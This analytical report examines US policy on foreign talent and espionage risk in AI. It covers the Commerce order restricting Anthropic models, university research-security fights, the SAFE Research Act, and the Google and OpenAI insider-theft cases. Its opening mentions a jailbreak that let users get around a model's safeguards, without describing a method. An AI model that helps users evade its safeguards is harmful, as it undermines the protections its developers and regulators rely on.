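Officials issued the order after learning of a jailbreak (a way for users to get around a model's safeguards), not in response to spying by staff. Anthropic said that the flaw was narrow and called the order a misunderstanding. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and some observers suspected that the order was retribution. Foreign employees lost access mainly because export law treats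 showing them a controlled model as an export. Insurance Journal notes that the order coincided with growing concern in Washington about insider threats, but the order isn't evidence that the government had found any at Anthropic.

Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, argued that applying the same rule to every company would make frontier models unprofitable and perhaps illegal to develop, because so many foreigners work on them at every major company. This fairly describes the position of a company that has just received such a letter. It is less convincing as a forecast, because it assumes that the government would grant few licences and that companies could not reorganise.

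Better preparation might have reduced the damage. Michael Volkov, a former federal prosecutor, told Oninvest, an investment news site, that Anthropic had no technical system for identifying foreign nationals among its users and employees, which he regards as the company's own failure. The criticism seems fairer for employees than for customers. American employers have to check every new hire's right to work, so Anthropic should already have had much of the information it needed about its staff. Checking every customer's citizenship would have been a huge task.

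Other companies saw the order as a threat to themselves. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* described fears of a wider crackdown on foreign AI talent. According to The State of AI's account of The Information's reporting, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a message that weekend that the company had argued forcefully with the government, because companies must recruit top people worldwide to keep a lead in AI. Kwon also admitted that OpenAI didn't yet know what the order meant for the rest of the industry. Kwon was writing to employees, some of whom must have feared that they would be next, and so had good reason to stress how hard OpenAI was fighting for them. The message doesn't show how large OpenAI believes the spying risk to be.

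A group of cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the administration to end the ban on foreign nationals, warning that the ban could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation. The settlement covered only those two models, so the department could send Anthropic or any other company a similar letter about a future model.

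Throughout these months, the companies' known objections were to nationality limits, visa fees and foreign staff losing access. There is little sign that they campaigned comparably against checks on individuals. This fits their interests, since they would lose far fewer researchers to individual checks.

### Does American leadership need talent from anywhere?

Kwon describes who works in American AI and predicts what would happen without some of those people. The description is largely right. More than a third of the leading researchers at American institutions trained in China alone. Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* adds that foreigners make up 70 per cent of full-time graduate students in AI-related subjects in the United States, and that 28 of the 43 top American AI companies have at least one immigrant founder.

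Although 65 per cent of the companies have at least one immigrant founder, a large majority of founders could still have been born in America. If every company had three founders, and 30 per cent of all founders were immigrants, about 66 per cent of companies would have at least one immigrant founder by chance. The 65 per cent figure also covers immigrants from every country, including those who became citizens long ago.

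The prediction has weaker support. A company may need many foreign researchers without needing people of every nationality in every post. It could hire freely for products, published research and most engineering, while setting stricter conditions for the small number of people who can copy model weights. Kwon doesn't distinguish between getting a job at the company and having access to its most valuable secrets, but most serious screening proposals concern access.

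OpenAI (2025) told the White House science office that the American lead depends on chips, data and energy as well as talent. A country with many more advanced chips than its rival can probably lose some researchers and stay ahead for a while. But good researchers find methods that save computing power, so a country that loses them will gradually lose some of the benefit of its chips.

China has come close to the frontier of AI with people it trained itself, including the core team behind DeepSeek's R1. This counts against the general claim that leadership in AI requires foreign talent. But the United States would find it harder to do the same, because an American industry that relied on its own graduates would have a much smaller group to draw on than China's does.

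Mulligan said that just half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. A critic could argue that 150 outstanding people are plenty for the few teams that handle the most sensitive work, but every company would want the same 150, and many of them already work at one of those companies. Under a strict citizens-only rule, their salaries would rise further, and some teams would have to settle for weaker researchers.

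Just Security notes that defence contractors, chipmakers and aerospace firms have controlled foreign employees' access to sensitive technology for decades. American companies in these industries remain among the best in the world, so predictions that screening would ruin AI companies are hard to believe. But most of these older companies built their teams with the rules already in place, while an AI company would have to break up teams in the middle of their work. The June order can't show how much harm this would do, because it lasted only eighteen days and Anthropic had switched the models off for its customers too.

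Supporters of skilled immigration add that researchers whom America rejects will strengthen its rivals. Neufeld (2026) told Congress that immigration policy can determine whether the next breakthroughs happen in the United States or among its adversaries. In the invented example, this harm is the $8 million. The argument is strongest for a Chinese researcher with an offer from a leading lab in Beijing, and weak for someone who would otherwise work in London or Toronto. It also assumes that the researcher would help China less by staying in America, which is true of nearly everyone except spies.

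In *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, Kraus (2025) makes the more modest complaint that foreign-born researchers power America's advantage in AI but the administration hasn't treated them as a priority. A reader could accept this and still favour strict checks for sensitive posts.

The people who want companies to favour American citizens have interests too. After the October arrest, Palmer Luckey, chief executive of the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, renewed their calls for the industry to focus on hiring citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft", according to Slashdot. Weapons makers must already follow arms-export law, which makes many foreign hires difficult. If AI companies had to follow similar rules, Anduril would lose little compared with the companies it competes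 with for engineers. Luckey may still be right about the danger, but supporters of the proposal need to explain where the replacements would come from, because very few American-trained researchers work abroad and could be brought home.

The companies therefore have a good argument against excluding all Chinese citizens, but a fairly weak one against stricter requirements for the few people with access to the most valuable secrets.

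### Has the October arrest changed their position?

No leading AI company appears to have withdrawn its support for foreign hiring since the FBI arrested OpenAI's Saudi engineer. OpenAI employees discussed whether the arrest would lead the Trump administration to press the company not to hire foreign nationals, one employee told The Washington Post. Some staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

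Less than two weeks after the arrest, Anthropic restated its position in a 2026 filing, telling investors that immigration limits could harm it. It had complained in a 2023 letter to the government of a shortage of qualified workers at home and of the limits of the H-1B system. In the filing, it also raised a newer worry, that its public positions on AI policy might lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". A government can more easily punish a company with many employees on visas, so relying on foreign staff may also make a company more careful about opposing the government in public.

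AI companies now discuss spies more openly. Constantin reports that before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and that state-backed actors might put pressure on employees after they joined. Anthropic has also warned investors that it may get too few foreign researchers. These warnings are compatible, since a company can want to hire from everywhere and still want to vet its recruits.

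The companies have recently taken more precautions, mostly without excluding researchers by nationality. Anthropic says that it vets personnel strictly and monitors for insider risk. Meta restricts access to its superintelligence laboratory by job. Other employees can't enter the building, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Chinese researchers still work in the laboratory, and according to one leaked list, half of its staff were from China.

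AI companies may face a harder test over cryptography research. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, is considering requiring security clearances for AI work on cryptography and demanding to see the findings first. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. Normally only American citizens can hold a clearance, so the requirement would in practice limit this research by nationality. The pause doesn't mean the companies have accepted such a limit. If the agency goes ahead, they will have to hand the work to citizens, give it up, or fight the rule as they fought the ban on access for foreign employees.

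## What do universities lose, and how have they resisted?

Universities have less to fear from theft than AI companies do, because they publish most of their discoveries. They also have different reasons for wanting Chinese researchers. Some Chinese students pay full tuition, others do much of the work in university laboratories, and scientists in China co-write papers with American professors. Universities have fought some of the rules that threaten these benefits, but accepted and even defended others.

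### Tuition and research labour

About 266,000 students from China were enrolled at American colleges and universities in the 2024–25 academic year. Grants or teaching jobs cover tuition for most doctoral students in science, but undergraduates and master's students usually pay in full. If two-thirds of the 266,000 paid an assumed average of $30,000, universities would collect about $5.3 billion a year.

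A large research university can probably survive without its share of that money. The University of Michigan has a budget of $16 billion, according to its president in *Testimony of Domenico Grasso* (2026). About 8,000 of its 73,000 students come from abroad, according to *Stanford University Student Testifies to Congress* (Gifford, 2026) in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. Even if each paid $60,000 a year, they would bring in $480 million, or 3 per cent of the budget, and only some of them are Chinese. The loss would be a larger share of the university's budget without its large hospital system, which the $16 billion includes. A small college with no hospital and few research grants could be in serious financial trouble.

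Gifts and contracts from China are smaller still at these universities. Chinese sources account for about $86 million of the $1 billion that Michigan has received from abroad. Stanford has received $413.2 million from China since 1986, out of $2.8 billion in foreign gifts and contracts, according to *Stanford could face DOJ scrutiny over foreign donations* (Prentice, 2026). The Chinese money averages about $10 million a year.

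Most of the students who pay the most tuition have no access to unpublished research. A master's student taking machine learning lectures is profitable for the university and learns little that isn't in textbooks. Unpublished methods are more accessible to doctoral students in AI laboratories, who cost the university money and may know about a new method months before anyone outside. Tuition therefore gives universities a reason to oppose cuts in student visas, but little reason to oppose checks on who works in a sensitive laboratory.

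Universities oppose strict limits in the laboratory because they would lose labour. Suppose four of a professor's ten doctoral students are from China. A ban on Chinese citizens would remove those four from the group's experiments, and the professor couldn't easily replace them with professional engineers, who cost several times as much as a student's stipend. Foreign students earn about half of American doctorates in AI-relevant fields, so many professors would face this problem at once.

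### Why export controls exempt open research

Universities can also appeal to a principle that the government adopted. In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from American campuses. President Reagan responded in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, which distinguished fundamental research, meant for open publication, from proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government was to classify the work, and agencies were to consider whether classification was needed before they awarded a grant.

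The fundamental research exclusion in export law follows the same idea, and it covers work in progress as well as finished papers. If a professor and a Chinese doctoral student are developing a cheaper way to train language models and intend to publish it, the professor can explain every step to the student without a licence, months before the paper appears. The exclusion still applies if a company sponsoring the work checks the draft for its own confidential information. But it does not cover controlled technology that the sponsor supplies or controlled equipment that the laboratory ships abroad.

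If a university lets a sponsor forbid publication, the project loses its exclusion from export controls, and the university might need licences for the project's Chinese members. Academics sincerely value openness, but it also lets foreign students work in the laboratory without licences. Much academic AI research would fall outside export controls even without the exclusion, because few training methods are controlled.

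The exclusion makes most sense when a thief would gain only a short head start, as when someone copies a paper three months before publication. But laboratories also have unreleased code, failed experiments and sponsors' data that they may never publish, and planning to publish a paper doesn't make their theft harmless. The Pentagon nevertheless judged, in guidance it updated in August 2025, that the benefits to its own researchers of taking part in open research "greatly outweigh any security benefit" from controlling fundamental research (quoted in Association of American Universities, 2025). The Pentagon's view deserves more weight than a university's because it has no tuition revenue to protect.

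### Foreign gifts and outside jobs

Universities have little reason to object to disclosing funding on grounds of openness, since scientists can publish freely and still report their funders. Their objections about cost, confusing rules and selective enforcement are stronger.

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act, added in 1986, requires universities to report large foreign gifts and contracts. It set the threshold at $250,000 a year. Moore told a House committee in written testimony that the Education Department opened several civil investigations of leading universities in November 2019.

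The Trump administration has since made foreign money a much bigger issue. Its inquiry into Michigan's gift disclosures followed smuggling charges against three of the university's Chinese students, according to Michigan Public's *UM president testifies before Congress on potential foreign threats to higher education* (2026). In July 2026, it began investigating whether Harvard lets Chinese donors create scholarships that exclude Americans, as the Associated Press' *Trump administration opens investigation into Harvard's financial aid for international students* (2026) reports. The same month, CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* described a State Department crackdown on universities that accept money from entities on government watch lists.

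In August, Harmeet Dhillon, a Justice Department official, said the department was preparing to investigate Stanford's foreign donations out of concern for sensitive research. Stanford replied that it carries out "rigorous due diligence" on gifts and sponsored research, and looks harder at money from countries of concern. Prentice also reports that Justice Department lawyers complained that the department had decided the outcome of its antisemitism cases against Ivy League universities in advance, for political reasons. If true, the complaint is a reason to check the department's claims about Stanford carefully, but it doesn't show that Stanford's disclosures are complete.

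A second set of rules concerns individual researchers. National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which Trump signed in January 2021, requires applicants for federal grants to disclose foreign appointments and funding. It also requires universities with large federal research budgets to run research-security programmes. The presidents of the Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU) defended this system in October 2025, telling Congress that the existing safeguards "are working".

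They had an obvious reason to praise the current rules, because they were arguing against a much stricter bill at the time. Stanford's record also gives some reason to doubt their claim. The university paid $1.9 million to settle allegations that its grant proposals left out foreign support for 12 faculty members, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stanford University Agrees to Pay $1.9 Million to Resolve Allegations*. But the settlement is better evidence that universities used to disclose carelessly than that they still do, because it predates the White House's July 2024 guidelines for research-security programmes, which Stanford University's *Academic Integrity and Undue Foreign Interference* lists among the rules.

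### The fight over the SAFE Research Act

The stricter bill was the SAFE Research Act, by John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The House attached it to its version of the annual defence bill in 2025. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Moolenaar, 2025) proposed barring federal research agencies from funding anyone who was affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" or had research collaborators who were affiliated with one.

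Researchers would have stayed ineligible for five years after ending such a tie, unless they ended it within 90 days of the bill's passage. Applicants would also have had to disclose five years of collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with ‘Hostile’ Foreign Ties* (Zhang, 2025). Agency heads could have granted waivers case by case. To justify the bill, Moolenaar cited his committee's reports on Pentagon-funded work with Chinese partners, joint institutes linked to China's military, and federal money for Chinese graduate students. He argued that such joint work strengthens China's armed forces at American taxpayers' expense.

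AAU and APLU objected most strongly to the bill's breadth. They said it would cover work with a former student who had gone home to China because a US visa required it, as well as language programmes, conferences and study abroad. They also argued that it would punish people for papers they had already published. For example, an AI professor could lose federal funding over a publicly available 2023 paper co-written with a former student who was by then teaching at a Chinese university that the bill treats as hostile. Punishing the professor wouldn't recover any secret, though the rule might stop closer and riskier collaborations in future.

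The associations were probably describing the bill's broadest possible reach. Waivers might have spared many harmless collaborations, but the associations doubted that agencies could run a waiver system, since many were losing their research-security staff. The staffing complaint had some basis. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna asked at a July 2026 hearing about the shrinking research-security office at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science.

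Faculty groups also worried about discrimination. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) describes a letter against the bill signed by more than 750 scholars and researchers. Zhang quotes the Forum's director as saying that the burden would fall mainly on Asian American scientists, who have been treated as "perpetual foreigners". The fear has some basis. The Forum's *AASF Briefs House Select Committee Staff for Hearing on CCP Economic Espionage* (2026) reports that a witness at a House hearing in June 2026 called for stripping 1.5 million Chinese Americans of their citizenship.

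AIP, a physics organisation, reported that negotiators left the SAFE Research Act out of the final defence bill. The House passed that bill by 312 votes to 112 on December 10, according to *House Passes NDAA Conference Agreement* by the AAMC, which represents American medical schools. The Scholar Forum credited its campaign for the act's removal, but the Senate had never included the act in its version of the bill, so negotiators might have dropped it even without any lobbying.

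Universities supported some limits. In the same round of lobbying, the AAMC and other higher education groups backed extending restrictions on Pentagon-funded research with "foreign institutions engaging in problematic activity". In a November letter, the Association of American Universities and its allies acknowledged the threat of economic espionage but called the SAFE Research Act "problematically broad". Like the AI companies, universities object more to sweeping bans than to narrow checks. This position suits their interests, but someone with no stake could reasonably hold it too.

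### What the government imposed in 2026

The universities' victory in Congress didn't last long, because federal agencies imposed some similar limits themselves. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the NSF moved from approving work with restricted Chinese institutions case by case to banning it, and that the ban includes work with those institutions' employees. A blanket ban takes fewer officials to run, which may matter to an agency that has lost staff.

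The Pentagon added some of China's most prominent universities to its research blacklist, according to China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026). The newspaper's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reports that academics feared a further proposal would nearly end federally funded work with China. The Chinese state owns China Daily and wants these collaborations to continue, so the newspaper's choice of critics isn't neutral.

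The Pentagon also ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). The universities ended more than 80 collaborations as a result, the House Select Committee on the CCP announced in October (*Moolenaar*, 2026). This shows how quickly universities give way when research money is at stake. We can't tell from it how many of the 80 were dangerous, because a university that might lose its federal grants would sensibly drop a harmless project as well as a risky one.

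### Student letters and visas

Moolenaar's committee asked about students before it turned to grants. In March 2025, it wrote to six universities, including Stanford, for information about their Chinese students. *Stanford statement on House committee information request* (2025) noted that the committee wanted totals rather than personal records. The university didn't refuse to supply the figures, but it argued for working with "the best and brightest students and scholars from around the world" while protecting research.

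A more serious threat came two months later, on May 28, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or studying in critical fields. The plan went well beyond Proclamation 10043, the 2020 order against graduate students with certain military ties. If visa officials had counted every link to the party, they could have excluded a very large number of people, since the party has about 100 million members and runs youth organisations and student groups across China.

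Trump reversed course within two weeks and said that Chinese students could keep coming as part of a trade understanding with Beijing. In August, he spoke of admitting 600,000. The White House later explained that this figure covered two years of visas and was not an increase. Trump kept defending the number despite anger among supporters, according to a Fox News headline, and argued that American colleges would suffer financially without foreign students.

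The president himself made the tuition argument that critics usually attribute to universities. Neither tuition nor a trade deal has anything to do with whether a particular student might steal research. The original threat was just as poorly targeted, because it would have removed students who only attend lectures along with those who work in sensitive laboratories.

Closer checks continued after the reversal. Grasso told Congress that by March 2026 Michigan was working with federal agencies to vet foreign students more thoroughly. Students deciding whether to apply also had to consider that the president had changed the policy twice in one summer and might change it again.

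### The Stanford investigation

Critics of academic openness worry about Stanford more than any other university. In May 2025, Elsa Johnson and Garret Molloy of the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, concluded that the Chinese Communist Party runs a "widespread intelligence-gathering campaign at Stanford", with AI and robotics among its main targets. *INVESTIGATION* drew on more than a dozen interviews with professors, students and China specialists, most of whom spoke anonymously.

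The article opens with a man calling himself Charles Chen, who contacted a student on social media. Johnson later told Congress that she was the student. Chen offered to pay for a trip to China, urged her to talk only on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and knew personal details that she hadn't told him. He had posed as a Stanford student for years and approached several others, nearly all of them women studying China. Experts who helped Johnson thought he probably worked for China's Ministry of State Security.

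Johnson's experience is alarming, but it is weak evidence about Chinese researchers at Stanford. The man had no connection with the university, so no check on its students or staff could have caught him. He was also pursuing people who studied China, and the article doesn't describe him trying to obtain AI research.

The evidence about Chinese students at Stanford is more relevant but harder to check. An anonymous China expert said that a select number of the roughly 1,129 on campus report to the Communist Party. One Chinese student said that many have handlers and "relay the information they have". Specialists told the reporters that the China Scholarship Council, a state body that funds an estimated 15 per cent of Chinese students in America, requires regular reports on their research. Georgetown's CSET had independently found, from translated agreements, that applicants must follow the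 state's research goals. This finding makes the scholarship claims more credible than most of the others.

None of this shows how much unpublished AI research has left Stanford. A report to a consulate might describe a secret method or summarise a paper already online. The article claims that Chinese law leaves students no choice but to obey, yet one of its experts says that some resist by handing over as little as they can.

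The one case the reporters name is weaker than it first appears. In 2020, prosecutors charged Chen Song, a visiting researcher at Stanford, with hiding her links to the Chinese military on a visa application. They alleged that she had sent updates on her research to a Chinese government body. Her field was neurology, and prosecutors dropped the case the following year. The reporters call it an espionage incident, but they explain in a note that they use "spying" in an everyday rather than a legal sense.

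Stanford University's *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025) neither confirmed nor denied the article's main claim. It said that the university was looking into the reports, had contacted federal law enforcement and did no secret research. It also asked readers to distinguish the Chinese Communist Party from Chinese and Chinese American members of the university.

Larry Diamond, Matt Pottinger and Matthew Turpin, China specialists at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied in The Stanford Review's *Letter to the Editor*. They agreed that the threat was serious but argued that Stanford was ahead of most universities in dealing with it. They also argued that using the word "espionage" too loosely could lead to flawed prosecutions, and warned against driving away talented students. They have a reason to praise their employer, but Pottinger and Turpin had both worked on China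 policy in Trump's first White House and were unlikely to dismiss Chinese spying.

Johnson later spoke about the investigation at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. She said of Stanford's Chinese students, "They're afraid for their families," according to The College Fix's *Reports of Chinese espionage at Stanford prompt freedom concerns*. In March 2026, she told a House committee that the FBI had warned her that Chinese agents were watching her on campus and her family elsewhere. The FBI hasn't commented publicly on the specifics, according to IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Claims Chinese Communist Party Spies Targeted Her*, so the public evidence for the warning is mainly her testimony.

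Johnson also testified that Stanford had been "very reluctant to engage" when she first reported the approach, and that it still had no system for reporting foreign intimidation. A Stanford spokeswoman told The Epoch Times that the university had contacted the FBI, that its research-security office had contacted Johnson directly, and that the campus now had a tipline for concerns about foreign influence. Both accounts could be partly true, because a university may have a good process for reporting threats to research and still leave a frightened first-year student without help.

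The Stanford Review suspects that fear of seeming racist keeps the university quiet. Its sources say the authorities prefer to cancel visas without announcing it. If so, the small number of known cases is only weak evidence that Stanford is safe, but cancellations that the public can't examine aren't evidence of a large spy network either.

### Tighter security, usually under pressure

Universities have strengthened their security in the past few years. Grasso testified that Michigan is setting common standards for visiting researchers, using background checks more widely, and more closely monitoring the biological material that enters and leaves its laboratories. Michigan also ended its relationship with a Chinese university after talks with two House committees. Gifford reports that University of Florida leaders told the same hearing they had also increased scrutiny of foreign influence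 on research.

Some of these precautions have gaps. At the hearing, Representative Elise Stefanik asked whether Michigan had audited its research after a case involving Chinese undergraduates and Camp Grayling, a military training site. Grasso said it hadn't, because the students were undergraduates with no access to the university's research. That may well be right, but without an audit Michigan is assuming the students had no access.

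Most of the known changes followed an arrest, a congressional inquiry or a threat to funding. This fits the suspicion that universities do too little when left alone, but doesn't prove it. Universities may publicise their precautions mainly when politicians ask about them, so other changes could go unnoticed.

### Who gains from openness, and who pays for leaks

Universities reply that openness produces the research others want to steal. Strong students come because they can publish and work with whomever they like, and their discoveries attract more strong students. The AAU and APLU presidents add that joint projects show American scientists where China has moved ahead, so ending them "foists a blindfold on the United States". Pentagon officials who fund a project with a Chinese partner can at least read the results.

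Critics answer that the university keeps the income while others bear the loss. Suppose a visiting researcher copies unpublished code from a robotics laboratory, and a Chinese company uses it to take a market from an American one. The laboratory might lose credit for a discovery, but the American company could lose its business, and taxpayers would have funded work that helped its competitor.

This is a good argument, but universities also miss out on most of the benefits their researchers bring to others. If a Chinese doctoral student graduates and spends twenty years at Google, the university may get only an occasional donation. Many of the China-trained researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed moved from American universities to companies after 2019. Since a university ignores much of the harm from leaks and much of the good its graduates do, its self-interest doesn't show whether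 it takes in too many Chinese researchers or too few.

The critics have a stronger case about precautions. A university pays the whole cost of checking a visitor's background, but companies and the public get most of the benefit. The university will therefore tend to run too few checks unless its research funders require or pay for them.

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer whose organisation helps companies and universities guard against economic espionage, wants Congress to require counterintelligence assessments of every federal grant recipient. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argues that a university hiring a visiting researcher can't tell whether China's Ministry of State Security has a contract with the visitor's home institution. Lyons would gain work from such a rule, and assessing every recipient would waste effort on fields with nothing worth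 stealing. But he is right that universities lack this information. Administrators can check a visitor's CV and publications, but only the government is likely to know about a secret contract, so universities need its help to screen for one well.

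## How large is the risk of theft by insiders?

Insiders have stolen AI secrets from American companies, and courts have convicted a few of them. Estimating how often this happens is much harder, because the public record contains only a handful of cases and many thefts probably never reach a court. The best-documented case, that of Google engineer Linwei Ding, is weaker evidence of Chinese state espionage than it seemed when the jury returned its verdict.

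### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding earned his first degree in Dalian, in north-east China, and moved to California at 23. He joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres that train its AI models. According to The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business that followed his trial closely, Ding started exchanging messages with a recruiter in China in August 2020. By early 2022 the recruiter had introduced him to six Chinese companies, without much success. In May 2022 Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer.

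That month, Ding began copying text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. By April 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors identified 105 trade secrets in the documents.

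The secrets described Google's AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The charges didn't concern model weights, but the software could help anyone who already has many chips.

Rongshu offered Ding about $14,000 a month. He accepted, left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. He named a Google vice-president as a referee to get into MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups. Prosecutors said that the vice-president had never met him and that Ding had set up the referee's email account. In November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that his company would "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

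### How Google missed the theft

Ding gave his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office while Ding was in China. His laptop's internet address showed that he was abroad, but Google didn't compare it with the badge records. The company's monitoring software looked for details such as a document's author and internal folder, which disappeared when Ding copied and pasted the contents. The software also had to search through the six million uploads and downloads it recorded each day.

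In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator called him by video at one in the morning, China time. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case. Later that month, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

Google discovered the rest only because someone outside the company told it about the presentation in Beijing. It suspended Ding's access within about an hour and went to the FBI a week later. Agents searched his house on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

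Google could have seen most of the warning signs without knowing where Ding was born. He had copied files in bulk, his badge and laptop were on different continents, and he was running another company. A background check when Google hired him in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since he didn't contact the recruiter until the following year.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former American defence intelligence official who tracks such cases, told The Wire China that Ding was unusually blatant. That is a good reason to suspect that Google and its competitors have missed others, since an engineer who copied files in the same way but kept quiet about it might well have gone undetected.

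### A proven theft, but no proven espionage

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, had ruled before the trial that they didn't have to prove that China had sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News.

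In August 2026 Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and kept the seven theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). At a hearing before the ruling, he had focused on the fact that Ding finished uploading the files in April 2023, while the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September onwards. Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. In a passage quoted by MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government".

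On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

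In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, on the investor MiraclePlus, and on three entities connected with MiraclePlus. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in them, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets, so the department didn't need to show that the Chinese government was involved. According to the prosecutors, Ding had deceived MiraclePlus.

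It is also unclear how much damage Ding did. Prosecutors said the documents would have let him "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. A defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could use the documents to rebuild even parts of the system. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone else. The trial didn't establish Lyons's claim to senators that "the technology is gone".

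### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors say he had no authority to enter the conference room where he allegedly planted a recorder, according to Kanchwala's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan*. The National's *OpenAI says Saudi citizen arrested over hidden recording device in office* (2026) reports that the device was plugged into the back of a television and covered with toilet paper. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials.

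The most suggestive evidence is Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), prosecutors said in a memo arguing to keep him in jail that he had exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project there. Alfozan replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his shares vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, three days after his arrest, and a note headed "Riyadh tasks" about finding an apartment and a job for his wife. After the arrest, a Saudi military official allegedly paid for the family's flight.

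All of this fits a spy preparing to leave, but most of it also fits an engineer moving home to a better job. A job offer doesn't explain the hidden recorder, though we can't tell from the recorder alone who was meant to hear the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about files, but less so about any conversations that may have been recorded.

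Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations, not espionage. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first held him without bail as a flight risk, but on November 24 agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan's lawyer had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). They were due to ask a judge on December 3 to send him back to jail, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

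OpenAI could have seen Alfozan enter a room he had no work reason to be in, and it might have seen his one-way ticket if he had booked it through the company. But many immigrants fly home on parental leave, so the ticket alone would have been poor grounds for suspicion. The company could hardly have seen the warning signs in his private messages.

### Thefts for other buyers, and by other thieves

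Some insiders steal from one American company for the benefit of another. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving in 2016 to found a start-up, which Uber soon bought. Google became suspicious when a supplier accidentally copied a Google employee into an email showing what looked like Google's circuit board design. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft in 2020, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, one and a half times as long as Ding's sentence. President Trump later pardoned him. Screening only for foreign ties would have done little to prevent Levandowski's theft. In 2025 the AI company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied its secrets before taking a job at OpenAI.

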